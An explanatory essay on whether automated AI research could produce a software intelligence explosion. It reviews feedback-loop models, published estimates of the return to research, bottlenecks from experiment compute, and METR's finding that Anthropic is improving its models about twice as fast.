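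Jaffe and Sherburn's other measure, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', grew more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Over ten months, the trend in compute use implies a tenfold improvement, but the trend in final results implies about a 1.6-fold improvement. The two can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows as the attempt goes on. If an expert improves very little in the last 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time. The tenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much better the resulting AI systems would be.

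The problems were also easier to check than much of frontier research. Scoring a solution usually took less than 10 minutes, and models could see their scores on practice data. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison with the experts also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

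Models also made some basic errors of judgment. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between repeats of the same experiment, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. Models could skip experiments whose results they could predict, but their predictions are improving slowly. Models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and at the current rate they would close 90 percent of it by about October 2030.

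Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a major component that was absent from earlier research. They also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. This fits Lambert's worry that AI will be good at small improvements and poor at new ideas, but the human experts didn't invent anything of that kind either. Nearly three-quarters of their solutions combined existing methods, and most of the rest followed a standard recipe. A 40-hour problem with a clear score may not require a new idea, so the test can't show whether models are worse than people at having them.

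The studies disagree less than they seem to because they test different skills. *TasteVal* tests whether a model can make progress on a problem someone else has chosen, with frequent feedback, while *TASTE* tests whether it can recognize a promising project before there are any results. AI may already be good enough at the first task to save a lot of experiment compute, even if people still need to choose the projects. Human judgment would then remain a bottleneck to the extent that choosing projects takes up researchers' time or requires slow discussion.

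### Progress that stays narrow

If AI improves mainly at work that is easy to check, AI research could accelerate while most other abilities improve at a steadier pace. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which determine how useful AI is in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the software feedback loop, so AI could become superhuman at making algorithms more efficient, and keep speeding up its own improvement, without becoming much better at running a business.

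Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they continue to benefit from better algorithms. Suppose the feedback loops in AI research have a total strength of 1.2. This exceeds one, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that each one percent rise in efficiency reduces the benefit broad capabilities get from further gains by 0.3 percent. Cunningham and colleagues' rule subtracts 0.3 from 1.2, leaving 0.9. Because this is below one, growth in broad capabilities slows even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

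The benefit could be divided this way if broad capabilities needed data that better algorithms couldn't replace, such as records of how people do particular jobs. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems. They also warn that the division is too neat. A narrow acceleration might include much of mathematics and programming, which would affect the wider economy, and skills learned there might eventually carry over to work that is harder to check.

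Current models show some evidence of such a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores of any models. Results from one small research organization can't represent the whole economy, but they show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short in an ordinary workplace.

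A narrow acceleration is only partly reassuring to someone worried about runaway progress. Most jobs could stay unchanged for years while an AI company gained systems far better than people at programming and AI research. If those systems then found a way to learn from much less data, as Forethought expects, broad capabilities might catch up quickly.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts to come from AI helping with some parts of AI development more than others. The gains should be largest on tasks where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and smaller on tasks where it takes many, such as finding a better basic design.

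Cunningham and colleagues show how a spurt stalls with a model in which training consists of two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the overall efficiency of training, A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the process that it can. The compute needed for a process is one divided by its efficiency, so the formula adds the compute needed for the two processes.

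Suppose that a training run uses 1 unit of compute, with 0.1 units going to the process that AI can't improve and 0.9 to the other. A₁ is then 10, A₂ is about 1.11, and A is 1. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, that process needs only 0.09 units. The whole run now uses 0.19 units, so overall efficiency is 1 divided by 0.19, or about 5.3. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 0.109 units and raises overall efficiency to about 9.2. Overall efficiency can't exceed 10, however much the second process improves.

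The table shows the overall gain in efficiency for different starting shares of compute. The limit follows the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

| Improvement in the process that AI can help with | Other process starts at 50% of compute | Starts at 10% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
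| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

A spurt can stop accelerating long before it reaches its limit, because the feedback from better AI weakens as the improvable process uses a smaller share of the compute. For example, suppose that making this process 1 percent more efficient directly speeds up its further improvement by 0.5 percent, and that a 1 percent gain in overall efficiency speeds it up by another 1 percent by producing smarter AI.

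Initially, the process uses 90 percent of the compute, so improving it by one percent raises overall efficiency by 0.9 percent. The total feedback is 0.5 plus 0.9, or 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues' condition then requires subtracting 0.1, because each improvement shrinks the process's share of the compute, so the next one matters less. The result is 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Once the share has fallen to 75 percent, the feedback is 0.5 plus 0.75, minus 0.25, which is exactly 1, and the acceleration ends. By then, the process is three times as efficient as at the start, and the whole run is 2.5 times as efficient. The run's efficiency can still rise fourfold before reaching its limit of 10 times the starting level, but ever more slowly.

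A company could easily mistake such a spurt for the start of a lasting intelligence explosion. To tell the difference, it would need to know which parts of its development process AI is improving and how much compute the other parts use. Cunningham and colleagues recommend collecting this information.

A stall might not last, however, because researchers would have a strong reason to work on the bottleneck. In the example with a 10 percent starting share, making the neglected process ten times as efficient at the start would raise overall efficiency by only about 10 percent. If AI had already made the other process 100 times as efficient, the same improvement would raise overall efficiency from 9.2 to about 53 times its starting level, nearly a sixfold gain. Progress can therefore slow for a time at a bottleneck, then jump when someone removes it.

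## Whether better AI outpaces the growing difficulty of new ideas

New ideas get harder to find, which would be an obstacle even for a company with plenty of chips, time and data. Economists have a simple model that compares this growing difficulty with the extra research that better AI supplies.

### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

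G = R^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, G is its growth rate and R is total research effort, each relative to a starting level of 1. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. β (beta), also an exponent, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. When efficiency has quadrupled, A^β is 2, so the same researchers make progress at half the original rate, and restoring that rate takes twice the effort. Keeping a steady pace therefore takes one doubling of effort for every two doublings of efficiency. The model defines the return to research as λ divided by β, which is 2 here.

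In a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required more and more research. In an Interconnects post, Lambert borrows a version of this idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen thought that the more scientists learned about intelligence, the harder further progress would become, which he called the "complexity brake".

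Progress can be fast even as new ideas get harder to find, as it has been in computer chips. Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative research spending on computing hardware halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. These returns are very high, though they may be overestimated, and chip research still needed ever more people and money. High returns lead to runaway progress only if the technology being improved also does the research. Chip progress did not run away, because better chips did not replace the people who designed them.

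### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI can do its own research, and better algorithms add to that research in two steps. They produce a more capable model, and the more capable model gets more research done. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return to research by the strength of each step. With staff and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating if:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

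Suppose that one percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and that one percent more capability raises research effort by 0.8 percent. Multiplying these elasticities shows that one percent more efficiency raises effort by 0.4 percent. If the return to research is 2, the full product is 0.8, which is less than 1, so progress slows. Each doubling of efficiency raises effort by 32 percent, but keeping up the old pace would take 41 percent more.

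The condition follows from the Jones model. If a and b are the two responses, research effort is proportional to A^(ab), and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λab − β). The growth rate rises with A only if λab is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the three-part product.

If doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, the two responses multiply to 1, and the condition becomes that the return exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson use this version because AI does all the research in their toy model.

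If people still do some of the work, or research also needs experiments, doubling efficiency less than doubles effort, so the return has to be higher to compensate. In the extreme case of a compute cap, the effort added by each doubling of efficiency falls toward zero, and no return is high enough. Effort could also more than double if smarter AI researchers are worth more than extra copies of the old ones.

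### Estimates of the return

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made the most widely used estimates in a 2024 survey, which they introduced in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* They compared gains in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in each field. Forethought reports these central estimates:

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
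| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The plausible range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and Eth and Davidson consider the other fields less relevant to leading AI systems. The vision figure also measures how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the growth of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one.

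Eth and Davidson also made their own rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while measures of the programming workforce in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of about 4, which they advise readers to treat with great caution.

Their overall range of 1 to 4 depends heavily on judgment. They reason that the studies miss gains from methods applied after the main training, which could as much as double the return, and new capabilities, which could plausibly double it again. They then roughly halve the range to allow for fixed hardware. Each adjustment is big enough to move a figure of 1.4 across the threshold or back.

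Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. But papers are a poor measure of effort. A count of language model papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision work that largely inspired "residual connections", a technique language models rely on.

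A second method uses OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025 to estimate the return to research effort. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. The estimate depends on whether the efficiency gains are attributed to compute, staff or both.

| Treatment of OpenAI's inputs | Return |
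|---|---|
| Staff get all the credit | 1.3 |
| Compute gets two-thirds of the credit and staff one-third | 0.96 |
| Same weights, but compute stops growing and only labor increases | 0.32 |

Ho and Whitfill use the second and third treatments. In the third, research effort rises by only a third of a percent for each one percent of extra labor, so they divide the return by three. Dividing by three also takes all their other estimates below 1. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 would become 0.33 to 1.33, mostly below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI had already warned that modeling progress as driven only by thinking overstates the case for runaway acceleration.

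Other errors could mean the true return is higher than estimated. OpenAI benefits from academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Counting them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimated return. The estimates also assume a constant rate of algorithmic progress, but progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

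A more basic weakness is that Jones designed the model for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply research labor many times over within a few years. The model implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress almost at once, but experiments would still take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of software limits what extra effort can achieve at any moment, but its parameters are harder to estimate. The historical returns are therefore better evidence about the early stages of automation than about a workforce of millions.

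### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the three-part condition. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year, so how they weight the two in measuring effort makes little difference. Equal growth in efficiency and effort gives a return of 1. Calculating the return from growth rates this way works only while progress is steady, so it becomes less reliable once an acceleration is under way.

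They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which corresponds to the 4.5 ECI points that a model gains from each doubling of effective compute. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency must also double research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, this means research effort must rise by about 15 percent per point (1 divided by 6.5, with continuous compounding). A company would meet the condition if its research productivity rose by 15 percent when it switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which is one point better.

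Using the ECI as the measure doesn't affect the conclusion. If the scale had twice as many points, each doubling of effective compute would add nine points, but each point would have to contribute only half as much.

The actual increase per point is much harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in the spring of 2026. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. A doubling of efficiency therefore raises research effort by just under 50 percent, less than the 100 percent that self-sustaining acceleration would require.

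The product of the three terms is about 0.56. When a loop's strength is below 1, progress still needs more staff or chips, but the loop can speed it up a lot. In the Jones model, if staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, a loop with strength s eventually makes progress at least 1/(1 − s) times as fast as without the loop. That is about 2.3 times as fast at a strength of 0.56, enough to turn threefold yearly gains in efficiency into twelvefold gains, and ten times as fast at 0.9.

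The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The loop could even have crossed the threshold recently without the average over 16 points showing it. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average gain per point would still be 9 percent, but each of the last 4 points would have added more than 17 percent.

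### A change that reverses the verdict

The threefold rate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study that covered only pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge amount of text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a tenfold estimate for all the methods that go into a model. That estimate comes from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which appeared in an Epoch AI newsletter for more opinionated and informal work.

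The paper doesn't run its calibration with the tenfold figure, but the result is easy to calculate. A tenfold gain is about 2.1 triplings, so if research effort still triples each year, the return rises from 1 to about 2.1. The threshold then falls from 15 percent per ECI point to about 7 percent, and the estimated 9 percent is high enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The table shows the same calculation for each rate of algorithmic progress that the paper lists. In every row, research effort triples each year, each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 ECI points, and each point raises research effort by 9 percent.

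| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, as used in the paper | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All methods | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All methods | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

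The conclusion about whether the loop already sustains itself changes at a rate of about sevenfold a year. The two estimates that cover all methods fall on either side of that rate, so the calibration leaves the question open.

Changing only one number also mixes figures from different years. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort grew threefold partly because that figure matched the date of their estimate of algorithmic progress. They say effort has grown much faster since then, given the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents. If effort grew more than about 3.7-fold in the same year that efficiency grew tenfold, the loop would fall back below the threshold. If effort also grew tenfold, the return would be 1 again and the threshold would go back to 15 percent.

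Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms and more training compute have the same effect on capability. If Gundlach's results hold, including the 1.5-fold rate for small models, the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion on fixed chips might start out weaker than this assumption implies. That rate is probably too pessimistic, though, because it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining.

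### Naam's larger gap

Naam uses the model from the same paper but calculates that the loop must become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is the self-sustaining level. In the paper's calibration, the loop needs to become only about 1.8 times stronger.

The difference must come mainly from the model's input values. The most uncertain is how strongly research effort responds to capability, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. Their 9 percent figure relies on two generous assumptions, and correcting them is enough to produce a gap as large as Naam's.

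The first assumption is that a fourfold labor uplift increases research effort fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that effort should rise by less, because research also needs compute. If labor has a weight of one-third, as salary costs suggest, a fourfold uplift raises effort only 1.6-fold. Effort would then rise about 3 percent per ECI point, and the loop would need to become about 5 times stronger.

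The other assumption is that the reported fourfold uplift is accurate, though the paper describes that figure as very likely too high. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With a twofold uplift and the same weight for labor, the loop would need to become about 11 times stronger. Naam also argues from OpenAI's data that the loop is weak.

Correcting for labor's share also undoes the reversal from the tenfold estimate. With a return of 2.1, a fourfold uplift and a weight of one-third for labor, the strength of the loop is about 0.4. Even with Greenblatt's larger weight of 0.55, it is about 0.65. Because there is good reason to make this correction, the evidence available in September favors the view that the loop was still below the threshold, and probably further below it than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests.

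Naam's estimate and the paper's are both below 1, but they imply very different rates of progress. If staff and chips keep growing, Naam's loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually raise threefold yearly efficiency gains to between 3.4-fold and 3.9-fold, and the paper's 0.56 would raise them to twelvefold. Naam's figure therefore supports gradual progress, while the paper's rules out only a self-sustaining acceleration. Both are averages from a period when AI was taking over more research, which also fits METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Neither is therefore a safe guide to the loop's strength in 2027.

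### Smarter researchers and harder ideas

Diminishing returns to intelligence are a separate problem from ideas getting harder to find. Ideas get harder to find when the same researchers need longer to make each improvement than the one before. Returns to intelligence diminish when each gain in researchers' intelligence helps less with the same problem, as Amodei suggested in 2024. One field could have many easy problems left that a genius would solve no faster than a competent student, while another could be running out of easy problems but still reward every gain in ability.

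The two also affect different parts of the condition. Harder ideas lower the return to research, while diminishing returns to intelligence reduce how much research effort rises with capability. Falling research productivity in agriculture or semiconductors reveals little about diminishing returns to intelligence, because the human researchers in those fields did not become many times more intelligent.

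Most models include the number of AI researchers but not how smart they are. Ho and Whitfill object that infinite copies of GPT-2 would achieve little, and that nobody knows whether doubling researchers' intelligence is worth as much as doubling their number.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that one extra ECI point has the same effect as running about 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI researcher. They base this on a 2023 Epoch AI study of how developers can trade training compute for compute spent on running a model. If a company spends its money efficiently, the effect on total research effort is the 15 to 30 percent gain multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running agents. For example, if running agents takes 20 percent of the research budget, one ECI point raises research effort by 3 to 6 percent.

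To reach the 15 percent threshold, agents would have to account for about half of all research spending if each point is worth 30 percent more copies, and all of it if each point is worth 15 percent. With the return of 2.1 from the tenfold estimate, they would have to account for between a quarter and a half. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on agents is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This second method also puts the loop below the threshold, but the shortfall could shrink quickly if companies keep moving money to agents. The exchange rate is weak evidence because it combines two studies that used different tasks and older models.

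So far, greater intelligence seems to have brought increasing returns in AI research. GPT-2 could not do useful research, and later models became useful only after they could write working code and carry out long tasks. This pattern might continue as AI takes over the remaining parts of the job, but returns could diminish after that.

Eth and Davidson note that human abilities vary widely, and they see no sign of a limit near the top of the range. AI researchers expected a sixfold speedup from uniformly excellent colleagues, which also suggests that greater ability brings large gains. This evidence comes from differences between people, so it doesn't show what happens far above the best humans.

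Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more confident in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Because AI has progressed rapidly in fields where computers can check the answers, he now expects it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. AI's progress in mathematics is good evidence that a smarter model can solve problems that weaker ones could not. But the same gain in intelligence may help less in AI research, because researchers usually have to test their ideas on scarce chips, while a mathematician can finish a proof by thinking.

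Narayanan has a different worry, that making researchers more productive may not speed up progress. In what Narayanan calls the "production-progress paradox," individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make the problem worse, because researchers who use the same few models may end up with similar ideas. Reports of labor uplift would then exaggerate the growth of useful research effort. Narayanan suspects it is too early to know whether this is happening at AI companies, partly because people often recognize real progress only in retrospect.

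### The limits of software

Any software intelligence explosion must eventually slow down as software approaches the best performance possible on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson add that the sooner AI can do all AI research, the more room for improvement will remain.

The values in Forethought's simulation give a rough idea of how soon that would happen. If the return starts at the median of 1.2 and falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency, reaching zero at the limit, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the doublings. Forethought's range for the limit runs from a million to 10 quadrillion times the starting efficiency. Acceleration would therefore end after a tenfold improvement at the low end of the range and about a 460-fold improvement at the high end.

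A return that starts at 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, would stay above 1 until software was more than 20,000 times as efficient, even with the lower limit. The starting return therefore matters at least as much as the limit, and better estimates of the starting return would be more useful than better guesses about the best possible software.

Other algorithms have improved at very different rates. In a study of algorithms for large problems, close to half of the types had barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Some of the types that barely improved may have reached their limits early. Language models have been improving quickly, but that doesn't show how much more they can improve.

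The Jones model can also exaggerate how abrupt an acceleration would be. If AI does all the research and the return stays above 1, the model predicts infinite progress by a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this requires the time between one generation of AI and the next to shrink rapidly toward zero. Progress can be faster than exponential even if that time stays constant. If each generation took three months, efficiency might double in the first, quadruple in the second, and grow 8-fold and 16-fold in the next two. AI would be 1,024 times as efficient after a year, but its efficiency would never become infinite.

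## What has been measured inside AI companies

Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development depend on how much it helps researchers, which people can misjudge badly. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent, but it had slowed them down by about as much. Kwa (2026) of METR attributes the slowdown partly to their having little experience with AI.

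That result is now out of date. The developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR has since found that it can't run a similar trial because too many developers want to keep using AI.

Surveys have replaced the trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median answers were that AI had made people's work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Speed should rise more than value because people also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial that found a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the trial involved different people and measured time instead of value. Still, the contrast is a reason to suspect that respondents' estimate of a twofold gain in value for March 2026 is also too high.

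Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have had more basic problems. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that one such survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. The company cautioned that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

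Kwa calculated what an eightfold increase in code could mean for research. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. With a constant elasticity of 0.5 for code, labor uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The table shows that this result changes little if code can replace other research work more or less easily than assumed.

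| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Speedup in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

An elasticity of zero would make other work a strict bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the rest of their work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code rules this out, provided the extra code is useful. Kwa also considers values below 0.5 implausible, because they would require AI to make coding more than 23 times as fast. The calculation is evidence against a hard limit within the researcher's own job, but it leaves out the need for experiment compute.

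The extra code may not be as useful as the old code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's engineers write about 1.8 times as much code as they need, their useful output has risen only 4.4-fold. From that figure, and assuming AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, Kwa gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Staff may also be writing programs of little value. In July, Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

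Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 to 2.8 makes software progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast if experiment compute stays fixed. If software provides half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress becomes 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace. Anthropic also said that AI helped mostly with engineering, not with research judgment.

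### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Neither code nor surveys show how fast a company's models are improving. METR staff tried to measure this directly while working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models.

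Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
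| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

In the main analysis, Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year. But the 95 percent interval is too narrow, because it accounts only for errors in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. At the low end, 1.1 times the earlier rate, progress would have barely accelerated.

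METR said the figure may be lower, at 1.4, when other companies' models are included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period before October 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration. If a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress looks 1.9 times as fast. But if the company's normal rate was 13 points and it had a bad year or two, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

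Results from unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with progress otherwise at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation less plausible. METR dated each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could start using it.

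METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in October, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them.

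Researchers mostly described AI as assisting them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw "signs of life" that it soon might.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the finding is right, Anthropic is probably not yet close to a limit on its pace. But the company is also adding chips, so it could avoid a shortage in the coming year even if labor is a poor substitute for experiments. The finding is much weaker evidence about progress on a fixed stock of chips.

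Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the finding. Besides the details of bottlenecks, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful, because the difference between efficiency tripling and growing tenfold each year can determine whether the feedback loop sustains itself. They might not have settled the question, though. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

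METR kept control of its conclusions but was not completely independent of Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticized redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

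### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold labor uplift starts from the doubling of overall progress, and each step adds an assumption.

Cotra first assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth in effective compute, they must now improve three times as fast; if they provided two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a wider range of two to three times because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

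Cotra then estimates the increase in labor from the speedup in algorithms. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important and combine with constant elasticities, so there is no cap on how much extra labor can speed up progress. The calculation also treats experiment compute as if it had grown no faster than before. Under these assumptions, labor must rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times implies a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times.

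Cotra also accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labor just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the required uplift might be about tenfold.

A rough calculation shows how much this last step depends on when the acceleration began. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, the return to research is 1, and algorithms have improved at double speed for three months. Efficiency is then 1.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been, so research effort must also be 1.3 times as high to keep up the pace. If labor provides half of that effort, it must be multiplied by the square of 1.3, or about 1.7. An uplift of 6, from the middle of Cotra's range, becomes about 10. If double speed had lasted six months, the uplift would become 18.

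The result is just as sensitive to the other steps. The next table omits the allowance for ideas getting harder to find. It is based on the assumptions that AI caused the entire acceleration and that algorithms previously provided half of the growth in effective compute. Greenblatt gives labor a weight of 0.55, while the share of model training costs that goes to salaries suggests a weight of about one-third.

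| Overall acceleration | Labor uplift if labor has a weight of 0.55 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 7.4 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 19 | 25 | 125 |

An uplift of 125 is hard to believe, so either progress has not tripled in speed or labor matters more than its share of spending suggests. But METR's public evidence does not rule out an uplift of about 3.

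Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift closely matches reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The reports came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. They don't confirm the calculation, because they would also have been consistent with many other results. Even an exact figure of ten would not be enough to determine the cap on research with fixed compute, because ten times the labor produces similar speeds whether the cap is high or doesn't exist.

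### Research compute as a rival explanation

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for research. Tadepalli argued on November 28 that this research compute explains much of the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so extra chips for experiments become more valuable and the company has a reason to add them.

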